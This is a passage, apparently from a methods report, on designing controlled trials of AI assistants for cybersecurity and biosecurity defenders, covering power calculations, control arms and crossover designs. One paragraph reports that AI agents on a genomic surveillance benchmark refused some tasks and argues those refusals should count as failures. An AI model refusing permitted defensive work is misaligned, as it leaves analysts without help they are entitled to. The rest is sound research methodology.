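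The tools can still be unrealistic. In February 2026, up to 40 blue teams used Elastic's security software in Defence Cyber Marvel, a British military exercise. Garside explains in *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026* that the company stopped the software from blocking attacks automatically and switched off the memory scanning that would have found most of the attackers' hidden programs, because otherwise the red teams would have had little to do. The blue teams got full protection only towards the end. The weaker protection probably made AI help look more valuable than it would be on a fully protected network, because analysts had to deal with attacks that the software would normally have stopped.

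Every blue team in that exercise had Elastic's AI assistant, so there was no control group. A 24-hour university hacking contest described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) also lacked one, because all the study's participants had an assistant. The researchers ran autonomous agents on the same challenges, so they could compare people using AI with AI alone. An AI research team also joined the Locked Shields rehearsal, but Pihelgas reports no comparison of teams with and without AI. Wang, Moore and colleagues compared AI systems on recorded data after their exercise ended.

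The closest thing to a comparison of defending teams with and without AI comes from SimSpace, which provides simulated environments for security exercises. Halldale's *AI Confidence Outpaces Actual Cybersecurity Readiness Scores* reports the company's finding that AI tools at first lower a team's performance by 10 to 20%, but that performance improves with repeated testing. The article mentions no control group, and teams may improve over several exercises whatever tools they use. None of these exercises has produced a randomised comparison.

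Organisers could run a trial by switching the assistant on for a random half of the blue teams and leaving every team's other tools unchanged. They would have to stop the red teams from concentrating on the blue teams that looked weakest, perhaps by fixing the main attacks in advance, although that would make the attackers less realistic. Switching the assistant on and off for the same team on alternate days would be less reliable, because an intruder who gets in on Monday may still be in the network on Tuesday.

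## How many defenders a trial needs

The Locked Shields rehearsal had 16 blue teams, so a trial there could have compared only eight teams with eight. With groups that small, a useful assistant could appear not to help because the best teams happened to be in the control group. Before recruiting, researchers need to work out how many participants it takes to tell a real gain from luck, which depends heavily on what the control group can use.

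### Power and the size of the gap

Two randomly chosen groups of analysts will score differently even if nobody has an assistant. A significance test gives the probability, P, that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. By convention, researchers call a result significant if P is below 0.05. Statistical power is the probability that a trial will reach significance if the assistant produces a gain of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which leaves a one-in-five risk of missing the gain.

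For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an analyst solves a case, a standard approximation gives the number of people needed:

*n* per arm = (*z* for significance + *z* for power)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of the control and treatment arms that succeed. The *z* values come from the bell curve and are 1.96 for 5% significance and 0.84 for 80% power. To detect a rise from 60% to 80%:

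1. The *z* values add up to 2.80, and the square of that is about 7.85.
2. The sum in square brackets is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.40.
3. The squared gap is 0.2² = 0.04.
4. The result is 7.85 × 0.40 ÷ 0.04 = 78.5, so each arm needs 79 people.

Suppose 80% of analysts solve the case with a new assistant. Without it, 60% solve it in a bare console, 70% with their usual tools, and 75% with those tools and an older assistant.

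| Control arm | Success without the new assistant | Gap | People per arm (P < 0.05) | People per arm (P < 0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare console | 60% | 20 points | 79 | 134 |
| Usual tools | 70% | 10 points | 291 | 493 |
| Usual tools and older assistant | 75% | 5 points | about 1,090 | about 1,850 |

The assistant is equally good in every row. But the formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed. If researchers plan for 79 people per arm and then decide to give the controls their usual tools, the power falls from 80% to about 31%, or to about 12% if they also add the older assistant.

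For scores, researchers replace the sum in square brackets with twice the variance. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread between people. In the invented example, suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Detecting the 12-point gain over the usual tools then takes about 44 people per arm, and detecting the 4-point gain over the older assistant takes about 393.

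Microsoft's trials of Copilot for Security show the same problem with real people. Edelman and colleagues tested about as many professionals as novices, but the professionals gained only 0.67 points and the novices 2.52. Detecting the smaller gain takes about 14 times as many people if scores vary equally within the two groups.

A company that can recruit 80 people per arm has an incentive to test its product against a bare console, where it has a good chance of a significant result. It has a poor chance against a full set of tools, which is the comparison a working SOC needs. Researchers should size a trial to detect the smallest gain that would change somebody's decision. Detecting a 5-point gain requires recruiting 2,180 analysts, which is unnecessary if a SOC wouldn't pay for a gain that small.

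### Whether to demand stronger evidence

The table's last column uses a significance threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims about the effects of AI. This threshold has a *z* value of 2.81 instead of 1.96, which raises every sample size by about 70%.

Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017), in *Redefine statistical significance*, proposed the 0.005 threshold for new discoveries in general. Their argument depends on how often the effects that researchers look for are real. Suppose 10 out of 110 are real. With 80% power, researchers would detect 8 of the 10. At the 5% threshold, they would also get about 5 false positives from the other 100, so 5 of the 13 significant results (38%) would be wrong. At 0.005, about 6% would be wrong. Benjamin and colleagues also cite projects that repeated published experiments. In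 psychology, 50% of results with P below 0.005 replicated, compared with 24% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. In experimental economics, the figures were 85% and 44%.

With a stricter significance threshold, trials of a fixed size will miss more real effects. The methods blog Replication Index gives the example of a trial with 50 people per arm and a true gap of 0.4 standard deviations. It would miss the effect half the time at the 5% threshold and 80% of the time at the 0.5% threshold.

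The stricter threshold is reasonable for a vendor announcing a new kind of benefit, but less so for a SOC choosing a subscription it can cancel. Assuming that only one in 11 AI assistants helps also seems too pessimistic, since several have already shown gains. If half of the assistants under test helped, only about 6% of significant results would be wrong even at the 5% threshold. Benjamin and colleagues say their proposal isn't a standard for policy action, and the 2026 guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct replications.

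### How the existing trials compare

The next table shows roughly what the main defender trials could detect with 80% power at the 5% significance threshold. It assumes an even split where the researchers did not publish arm sizes. The third column gives the smallest detectable gap in success rates on a yes-or-no task if 80% of the treatment arm succeeds, and the fourth gives the smallest detectable gap in scores, in standard deviations.

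| Trial | People per arm | Yes-or-no task | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Copilot, IT administrators | about 90 | 19 points | 0.42 |
| Conditional Access agent, identity administrators | about 81 | 20 points | 0.44 |
| Copilot for Security, novices | about 75 | 21 points | 0.46 |
| Copilot for Security, professionals | about 74 | 21 points | 0.46 |
| Dropzone AI | about 74 | 21 points | 0.46 |
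| Phishing triage, control and full treatment | 52 and 56 | 24 points | 0.54 |
| Reverse engineering, experts only | 24 with AI, 24 without | 36 points | 0.81 |

These trials mostly measured scores and times, so the last column is more relevant. They were large enough to detect big gains, and several did. But the 2026 guidelines advise planning for a gap of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there is no better estimate. Detecting a gap of that size at the 0.005 threshold takes between 167 and 296 people per arm, and none of these trials had even 100. *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy, Speed, and Consistency* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) described the Dropzone trial of over 140 people as large-scale. It was large for this field, but it would probably have missed a 10-point improvement on a yes-or-no task.

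Expert time is expensive. A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted to study lawyers but recruited law students because lawyers' time cost too much. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes a planned study of 25 graduate students and only 15 practitioners, which the researchers postponed because they had limited resources and needed ethics review.

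According to the guidelines, testing whether two groups gain different amounts takes about four times the sample of a test for an overall gain, if the difference between the groups is as large as the overall gain. If the difference is half as large, the trial needs about 16 times the sample. The same applies to a factorial trial of whether an assistant and the usual tools overlap.

### Why small trials exaggerate when they succeed

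Suppose again that the assistant raises success from 75% to 80%, and that a trial has 79 people per arm. With so few people, the observed gap has to be at least about 13 points to be significant. About one trial in nine would find a gap that large by chance, and the average gain in those trials would be 16 points, more than three times the true one. If the assistant instead raised success from 60% to 80%, the average gain in the significant trials would be about 22 points, only slightly more than the true 20.

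Researchers call this the winner's curse. It does the most damage when they publish or advertise only the significant results, because readers never see the other eight trials.

The professionals' 7% accuracy gain with Copilot for Security had a P value of 0.04, which implies a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to about 14%. Even if the true gain were 7%, an identical trial would have only about a 54% chance of reaching significance again. The 98% gain among novice reverse engineers, from 24 people and with P = 0.03, is even less precise. A similar rough calculation gives an interval from about 10% to nearly 190%. AI probably did help those novices, but 98% is more likely to be too high than too low.

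### What a non-significant result shows

A trial that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Basque and colleagues found a small, non-significant gain among experts and concluded that AI "does not impact" the experts' rate of understanding. But with 24 experts, the comparison could reliably detect only a very large gap, of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so a moderate benefit is quite possible.

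The same mistake matters more in Bono's phishing trial, where it concerns missed attacks. In the calculation with planted errors, analysts with the agent caught 70% of malicious emails and controls caught 79%. After adjustment for experience, analysts with the agent caught an estimated 4 percentage points fewer (P = 0.497). Bono took this and the other accuracy results to suggest that the productivity gains had "no protection costs".

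One of Bono's research questions was whether recall would stay within a narrow band, such as 3 points either side of manual work. The estimate of −4 points is outside that band. The P value implies a standard error of about 6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −16 to +8. In an organisation that receives 1,000 malicious emails a year, analysts using the agent might therefore miss 160 more of them or catch 80 more.

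To show that recall did not suffer, researchers would need an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that there is no difference and looks for evidence against it. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the difference is at least as large as some margin:

1. Before seeing any results, the researchers choose the largest change they would consider harmless, such as 3 points.
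2. They calculate a 90% confidence interval for the change, which corresponds to a 5% test on each side.
3. They claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −3 and +3.

In the phishing trial, the 90% interval is roughly −14 to +6. Even if the agent had no effect on recall, passing this test with 80% power would take about 1,800 analysts per arm, or about 33 times as many as Bono had. A SOC wouldn't object to better recall, so it could use a non-inferiority test, which checks only the lower limit, but that would still take about 1,300 per arm. Both sample sizes are rough because they rely on a rounded estimate.

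A bigger trial might well have confirmed a loss. If the agent catches 80% of malicious emails and analysts see only the emails it flags, they can't catch more than 80%. To stay within 3 points of the controls' 79%, they would have had to confirm 95% of the correct flags, but they confirmed only 88%.

The adjustment for experience, which shrinks the loss from 9 points to 4, also looks too large. Bono reports that recall was 8 to 9 points higher among the least experienced analysts, who made up 31% of the control arm and 20% of the full treatment arm. That difference in experience accounts for only about one of the five points the adjustment removes.

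On the original emails, where the agent made no mistakes, recall rose by 13 points (P = 0.045). Whether the agent reduces protection therefore depends mostly on how many malicious emails it misses. A SOC can measure that by running the agent on a large set of past emails, without recruiting any analysts.

### Testing each expert twice

Much of the random variation in a trial comes from differences in skill between people. A crossover design, like that of the reverse engineering trial, avoids much of this by comparing people with themselves. Let σ² be the variance of the scores, *N* the total number of participants and *r* the correlation between a person's two scores. The variance of the estimated gain is:

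Separate arms: 4σ² ÷ *N*

Crossover: 2σ²(1 − *r*) ÷ *N*

For equal precision, a crossover trial needs (1 − *r*)/2 times as many participants as a trial with separate groups, where *r* is the correlation between each participant's two scores. If the scores are uncorrelated, it needs half as many people, because each person provides two scores. If the analysts who score highest in one condition also score highest in the other, *r* is high and the crossover needs far fewer.

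A less drastic option is to keep separate arms but have everyone complete a task without the assistant before random assignment. Researchers then adjust the final scores for this baseline, as the 2026 guidelines recommend. The trial then needs about 1 − *r*² times as many defenders as it would without the adjustment, where *r* here is the correlation between the baseline and final scores.

Lakens (2014) calculates that detecting a gap of 0.5 standard deviations takes 64 people per arm, or 128 in total. The other designs would need approximately:

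| Correlation | Separate arms | Separate arms with baseline | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 128 | 64 |
| 0.3 | 128 | 117 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 128 | 96 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 128 | 66 | 20 |

The main danger of a crossover is carry-over, when the first session affects the second. A patient can wait for a drug to leave the body, but an analyst who has learned a trick from the assistant will still know it next week. Suppose half the participants use the assistant first, and this adds *c* points to their later unassisted score beyond what ordinary practice would add. If nothing else carries over, then:

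Measured gain = true gain − *c*/2

With a true gain of 12 points and *c* = 4, the trial would report 10. Carry-over can also inflate the reported gain. In the fraction experiment, people who had just lost their AI assistant did worse than people who had never had one, which would make *c* negative.

Researchers should randomise the order of the conditions, use different cases in the two sessions and report the first session separately, since nothing can have carried over into it. A test for carry-over is of limited help because it compares different people with each other and so has little power. A non-significant result doesn't rule carry-over out.

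Basque and colleagues used a crossover with two very different programs, which probably limited carry-over. But they analysed the scores with and without AI as if they came from separate people, which lost much of the design's statistical power. If the correlation between participants' two scores was 0.5, a paired analysis could have detected a gap of about 0.57 standard deviations among the experts instead of 0.81.

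They also concluded that the two programs were equally hard, partly because scores without AI did not differ significantly between them (P = 0.68). Across all the explanations, however, experts averaged 5.38 on one program and 4.21 on the other, and novices averaged 3.79 and 2.46. Random assignment keeps this difference from favouring either condition on average, but the difference still adds noise unless the analysis accounts for it.

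### Many answers from one person or team

Researchers can also give each person more cases. In the phishing trial, 167 analysts sorted 25 emails each and made 4,175 decisions. Those are not 4,175 independent pieces of evidence, because a careful analyst tends to be careful on every email. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results from one person are. If each person does *k* tasks, they provide as much information as this many independent results:

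*k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.2, an invented but plausible value, 25 emails sorted by one analyst give about as much information as 4.3 independent ones. However many emails each analyst sorts, that equivalent number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or 5. Extra cases help a lot at first, but they can't replace extra people. If researchers treat every decision as independent, their confidence intervals will be much too narrow.

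A trial samples cases as well as people. The Dropzone trial had 148 people but only two alerts, so we can learn little from it about how the assistant would do on other kinds of alert, and more participants wouldn't have changed that. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* covers a much wider range of cases, with 50 real incidents, but only 18 analysts, all at Google.

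Colleagues also resemble one another, because they share managers, procedures and advice. If researchers randomise whole teams of *m* people to prevent contamination, they must multiply the number of participants by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ now measures how alike teammates are. With teams of 12 and ρ = 0.1, the multiplier is 2.1, so detecting a rise from 70% to 80% takes about 611 people (51 teams) per arm instead of 291. The university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied had 10 to 20 student analysts and two full-time ones at any time, so such a trial would need about a hundred organisations of that size. Under the 2026 guidelines, researchers should publish their intraclass correlations, so later trials could use a measured value instead of the guess of 0.1.

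With eight teams per arm, as in the Locked Shields case, researchers could reliably detect a difference between the arms only if it was at least about one and a half standard deviations. A company with few teams could have each team use the assistant in randomly chosen weeks and work without it in the others. Lasting differences between teams would then largely cancel out, although analysts would carry what they learned in one week into the next.

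## Designing a control group for biosecurity defenders

Cybersecurity researchers have a handful of trials to learn from, but nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of an AI assistant for people who monitor pathogen genomes, screen DNA orders or review the safety of planned experiments. The closest trials involve infectious-disease specialists, epidemiologists and hospitals. Anyone planning a trial for biosecurity defenders therefore has to base the control arm largely on the work these defenders do and the tools they use.

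### The closest trials

One small trial tested an AI assistant on part of an outbreak specialist's job. Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, asked five experienced reviewers in Japan to summarise papers on mpox, assess them and propose clinical actions. Each reviewer handled four papers, some with a summary that OpenAI's o3 model had written in advance. For the other papers, they could use translation software but no AI tools, which is a sensible usual-tools control.

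Reviewers averaged 27.5 minutes per paper with the AI summaries and 34.5 minutes without them. After adjusting for differences between people and papers, the researchers estimated that the summaries saved 7.9 minutes per paper (95% confidence interval −1.5 to 17.3), so they may have saved no time. Every summary was accurate in both conditions, so the assistant could not have improved accuracy. The model also received only the first 10,000 characters of each paper, probably half or less of a typical one, so this was a weak test of what AI can do.

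*Generative Artificial Intelligence for Data Analysis* (Dhokotera, Joubert and colleagues, 2025) reports a Swiss trial in which students and staff analysed a simulated epidemiological dataset. The researchers planned a control arm without ChatGPT or the internet, but when only 31 people took part, they dropped it because it was the arm least like standard practice. Both remaining arms had ChatGPT, one alongside ordinary statistical software and the other in place of it. The trial therefore can't show how much ChatGPT would help an epidemiologist who doesn't have it.

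The best model for a usual-tools control is a trial of conventional software, *A Trial of Automated Outbreak Detection to Reduce Hospital Pathogen Spread* (Baker, Septimus and colleagues, 2024). It randomly assigned 82 US hospitals to keep their usual methods of detecting outbreaks or to add a statistical program that sent an alert when infections clustered in a way that chance would produce less than once in 200 days. Both groups followed the same protocol for responding to outbreaks, so the alerts were the only planned difference. The researchers also ran the program silently in the control hospitals, which let them count outbreaks the same way everywhere, and a trial of an AI assistant could do the same.

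Relative to the control group and to the period before the trial, hospitals with alerts had 22% fewer additional cases after an outbreak's first signal, but this result was far from statistically significant (P = 0.46). Covid-19 overwhelmed many infection-control teams about a third of the way through the trial. The reduction was 64% in the months before that, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

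### What four kinds of defender use today

An outbreak analyst looks for unusual clusters of illness and tries to find their source. *Strengthening field epidemiology capacity in Canada*, an evaluation of a training programme, describes trainees who mapped and modelled the spread of an outbreak, redesigned databases and automated reports. In *Why can't Epidemiology be automated (yet)?*, Bann, Lowther and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that AI could speed up coding and administrative work but still invented facts in literature reviews. An analyst who has already automated the weekly report will gain less from an assistant that writes code, so a fair control arm lets analysts use their own scripts.

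A genomic surveillance analyst works out which organisms are present in samples from patients, farms or wastewater, and whether anything about them is unusual. The analyst usually runs a pipeline, a series of programs that clean the sequence data, compare it with reference genomes and identify variants.

A reviewer of flagged DNA orders decides whether a customer has a legitimate use for a sequence that could contribute to a dangerous organism. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) describes the resources for this work, including software that ranks sequences by risk, standard forms, government watchlists, the customer's research history and approval from a biosafety officer. The work is hard even for scientists. A participant in one workshop, who had a PhD in biomedical engineering, left with more respect for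 the people who do it. A reviewer therefore needs colleagues to consult, both at work and in a trial.

A vaccine or drug researcher combines published work with unpublished laboratory results and uses software to design molecules and analyse experiments. OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, in April 2026 and plans to give vetted defenders access to it. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) promises pilots with experts and measurements of whether AI improves defence, but reports no trial results.

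| Role | What an internet-only control leaves out | What a usual-tools control must contain | Machine learning already in standard software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak analyst | Patient records, local test results, normal levels of each infection | Those data, statistical and mapping software, existing alerts, the analyst's scripts | Some programs that scan news reports for signs of outbreaks |
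| Genomic surveillance analyst | The laboratory's pipeline, earlier samples from the same place, computing power | The pipeline with its current settings, reference databases, results from control samples | Programs that turn the signal from some sequencing machines into genetic code |
| Reviewer of flagged DNA orders | Risk ratings, order history, contact with the customer and biosafety officer | Screening software, forms, watchlists, a scientific colleague | Some commercial services that check identity documents |
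| Vaccine or drug researcher | Unpublished results, laboratory equipment, licensed software | Those results, design and statistics software, colleagues, equal laboratory time | Protein structure prediction, such as AlphaFold |

Much of the specialist software in biology is free, and some of it runs on public websites. A skilled biosecurity analyst with only a browser could therefore recover more of their usual toolkit than a SOC analyst could. They would still lack private data and the settings their laboratory has refined over the years, so those may be the most important things to supply.

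Internet-only controls can suit some of these roles. At some DNA companies, customer service staff check a customer's research history by searching the web, so a control group with only a browser is close to normal practice for that step. The comparison can mislead when the work is more specialised. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores, but the experts were barred from consulting colleagues, which may have lowered their scores.

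The last column of the table shows why researchers can't simply ban all AI from the control arm. A drug researcher who lost access to structure prediction would do worse for reasons unrelated to the new assistant. A clearer rule would ban general AI assistants by name and list the machine learning tools that participants may still use.

### Tests of AI without assisted defenders

Researchers have more evidence about AI working alone. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 100 genomic surveillance tasks. For each task, an agent received sequence data, some context and a standard set of open-source programs, then had up to six hours to choose an analysis, run it and submit an answer for automatic marking. Among 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use tools, the two best each got 50.2% of answers right, and the worst got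 about 14%.

Averaged over all the combinations, agents did best at tracing a sample to its source (50%) and worst at spotting anomalies without being told what to look for (20%). They almost always used suitable programs but often chose the wrong reference, threshold or filter. These percentages exclude tasks that an agent refused. If refusals count as failures, the two leaders' scores fall to 40% and 47%. A defender trial should count refusals too, because an assistant that declines a task doesn't help the analyst with it.

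The benchmark can't measure uplift because no analysts took part. Suppose, as an invented example, that an analyst working alone gets 70% of tasks right, the agent gets 50%, and their mistakes are unrelated. An analyst who saw the agent's answers and always recognised the correct one would fail only when both were wrong, and would get 85% right (1 − 0.3 × 0.5). An analyst who always accepted the agent's answer would get 50%. The same benchmark score could therefore mean a gain of 15 points or a loss of 20, depending on how well people check the agent's work. The benchmark score is probably also out of date, since companies have released stronger models since July 2026.

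*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with two people at screening customers who order DNA. The screeners received the profiles of 41 real researchers, each paired with a simulated order, and checked facts such as the customer's institution and whether it was on a sanctions list. The best model was right about whether to raise a concern 90.2% of the time, and the people were right 89.0% of the time. Screening with that model cost $1.18 per customer, including a person's review of its report, compared with $14.04 without AI.

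Acelas and colleagues acknowledge that their human baseline was weak. It consisted of two coauthors who knew the field but were not trained screeners, and the researchers put much more effort into refining the models' instructions than into preparing the coauthors. The study also graded what the models found, not reviewers' decisions, so it doesn't show whether reviewers decide better with AI. The researchers recommend comparing AI-assisted screening with trained screeners on a company's own orders before the company adopts the system.

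The study also shows how much an AI system's performance depends on its own tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 89.8% of all the tests when it could query specialist databases and 83.7% with web search alone, the best and worst results of ten configurations. An assistant limited to web search could therefore look less useful in a trial than it would be at a DNA company.

Contact tracing lacks even a weak human baseline. Asnani, Fazliani and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Epira*, tested an AI interviewer that asks infected people about their symptoms and contacts. In simulated interviews, the version that runs on a local computer collected 88.9% of the required facts and 60.1% of the contacts. The same models without the system's fixed interview rules collected 31 to 42 percentage points fewer of the facts. The rules clearly help, but no human interviewers took part, so we can't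 tell whether a health department's staff would collect more or less than 60.1% of the contacts.

### Scoring several steps

The Los Alamos pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, makes a good case for measuring several steps instead of a single pass-or-fail result. Its ten participants were not defenders and had never worked in a biology laboratory. Over three days, they tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. The control group had only the internet, while the other five participants could also use ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model.

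| Result | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day 1, first attempt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Passed day 2, first attempt | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Passed day 3, first attempt | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The ChatGPT group was ahead by two people on the first attempt but by only one on each of the last two measures. With groups this small, every difference in the table could be due to chance, and experts had also helped anyone who got stuck. But the daily results show the groups differed most on the second day, which a single pass-or-fail result would have hidden.

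The table also shows a problem with tasks in which each step depends on the one before. By the third day, only one control participant and three ChatGPT users were left to compare. Random assignment had balanced the original groups, but not the people who got that far. The researchers recommend splitting the task into separate segments so that everyone attempts every step, even after failing an earlier one. They also recommend recording the number and type of mistakes at each step.

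The Swiss trial supports this advice. People who used ChatGPT in place of statistical software scored slightly higher on average than people who had both (9.4 versus 8.5 out of 17). Yet only about one in 15 of them avoided serious mistakes, compared with four in 15 of the group with both. That difference could also be due to chance, but an epidemiologist would want to know about it.

Some of the pilot's other advice suits attacker trials better than defender trials. Its researchers prefer tasks that almost nobody in the control group can finish, which makes sense for testing whether AI gives novices a new ability. Defenders already succeed at much of their work, so such tasks would not reflect what they normally do. The researchers also value detailed description above statistical tests, but a laboratory deciding whether to pay for an assistant needs an estimate of how much it helps.

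### Comparing trained biologists with themselves

METR (2026) calls for new trials of experts. Experts vary more than novices do, and the trials will have to account for this. A biologist three years past a doctorate and a professor with twenty years in virology both count as experts, and a small trial could easily put most of the professors in one arm.

In one proposed crossover design, each biologist completes one task with only the internet and a different task of similar difficulty with both the internet and AI. Researchers could also group the biologists by years of experience before assigning the order.

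Random assignment would balance the arms reasonably well in a trial with a hundred or more experts, so this design is not the only way to deal with such varied people, although supporters sometimes present it that way. The stronger argument for the design is that it needs a smaller sample, which matters because trained biologists are scarce and expensive.

The proposal needs one change for defenders, which is to include their usual tools in both conditions, not just the internet. The design suits computer work better than laboratory work, where a single task can take weeks.

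### A trial with genomic surveillance analysts

Suppose a public health agency wants to know whether an AI assistant would help its surveillance analysts. The following trial uses only sequence data from cases that laboratories have already resolved, so nobody handles a sample.

1. **Tools.** In both conditions, analysts use their usual pipeline, databases, scripts and documentation, and can search the web. They can also question a senior colleague who never sees the assistant. The only difference is access to the assistant.
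2. **Training.** Before the first session, everyone spends four hours learning the assistant and four hours practising with the pipeline.
3. **Cases.** The researchers prepare two sets of eight cases, A and B, with a similar mix of organisms and sample types. Two cases in each set are unusual. The researchers report results for routine and unusual cases separately, because unusual ones are rarer in real work.
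4. **Sessions.** Each analyst works on one set with the assistant and the other without it, two weeks apart. The time limit matches the laboratory's normal deadline.
5. **Answers.** For each case, analysts complete a form with five questions worth 20 points each: whether the data are good enough, which reference to use, what the sample contains, whether it is unusual and what to do next. In half of the cases, they see the correct answer to each question before moving on, so an early mistake doesn't spoil the rest. In the other half they don't, because real mistakes carry forward.
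6. **Grading.** Two experts grade the forms under random codes. In the Swiss trial, graders could sometimes guess the arm from output that participants had pasted in, so this form accepts only short typed answers.

Bhasin and colleagues found that a file name or a stray label was often enough for an agent to name the organism without analysing the data. The researchers running the trial should remove such clues from the past cases and avoid cases with published answers. But they should keep the context an analyst would normally have, such as the season and the type of sample.

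If most of the analysts already use a general AI assistant, the agency may prefer to let them keep it in both conditions and measure incremental uplift.

The researchers randomly divide the analysts into four equal groups. The last column of the table shows the gain they would measure in each group if the assistant's true gain were 8 points, set B were 5 points harder than set A, and practice added 3 points in the second session.

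| Group | First session | Second session | Score with the assistant minus score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A, without | Set B, with | 8 − 5 + 3 = 6 |
| 2 | Set B, without | Set A, with | 8 + 5 + 3 = 16 |
| 3 | Set A, with | Set B, without | 8 + 5 − 3 = 10 |
| 4 | Set B, with | Set A, without | 8 − 5 − 3 = 0 |

The four results average 8, the true gain. Each set and each session is used equally often with and without the assistant, so the effects of difficulty and practice cancel out. This balancing doesn't cancel out carry-over, so the researchers should also report the first session separately.

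If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a gain of 8 points is 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting it with 80% power at the 5% threshold takes about 196 analysts in a parallel trial, 98 per arm. If the correlation between a person's two scores is 0.6, the crossover needs 196 × (1 − 0.6)/2, or about 40. Recruiting 48 would allow for a few dropouts.

The saving depends on that correlation, which nobody has measured for this kind of work. If it were only 0.3, the crossover would need about 69 analysts, and a trial of 40 could reliably detect only gains of about 10 points or more. A small pilot would help estimate the correlation. If carry-over is a serious concern, a trial with separate arms and an unassisted baseline test would need about 125 analysts at a correlation of 0.6.

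Even if it went perfectly, this trial would leave several questions open:

- It would not show how analysts perform in a new outbreak. Past cases have settled answers and usually good reference genomes, while a new pathogen may have neither. The benchmark agents did worst when they had to spot an anomaly without a prescribed target, so the assistant's gain could shrink when analysts need it most.
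- It would say little about cases on which experts disagree, because graders need an agreed answer.
- It could not rule out a small rise in missed threats. Forty analysts with two unusual cases each make only 80 such judgements with the assistant and 80 without it. A rise in misses from 10% to 15% would usually go unnoticed.
- Two sessions can't show whether analysts would improve with months of practice, or lose some of their skill at working without AI.
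- Better reports would not necessarily mean fewer infections. In the trial by Baker and colleagues, the statistical program found 647 outbreaks while routine methods found 23, yet the alerts did not significantly reduce the size of outbreaks over the whole trial. Many hospital teams said they were too busy with Covid-19 to respond properly.
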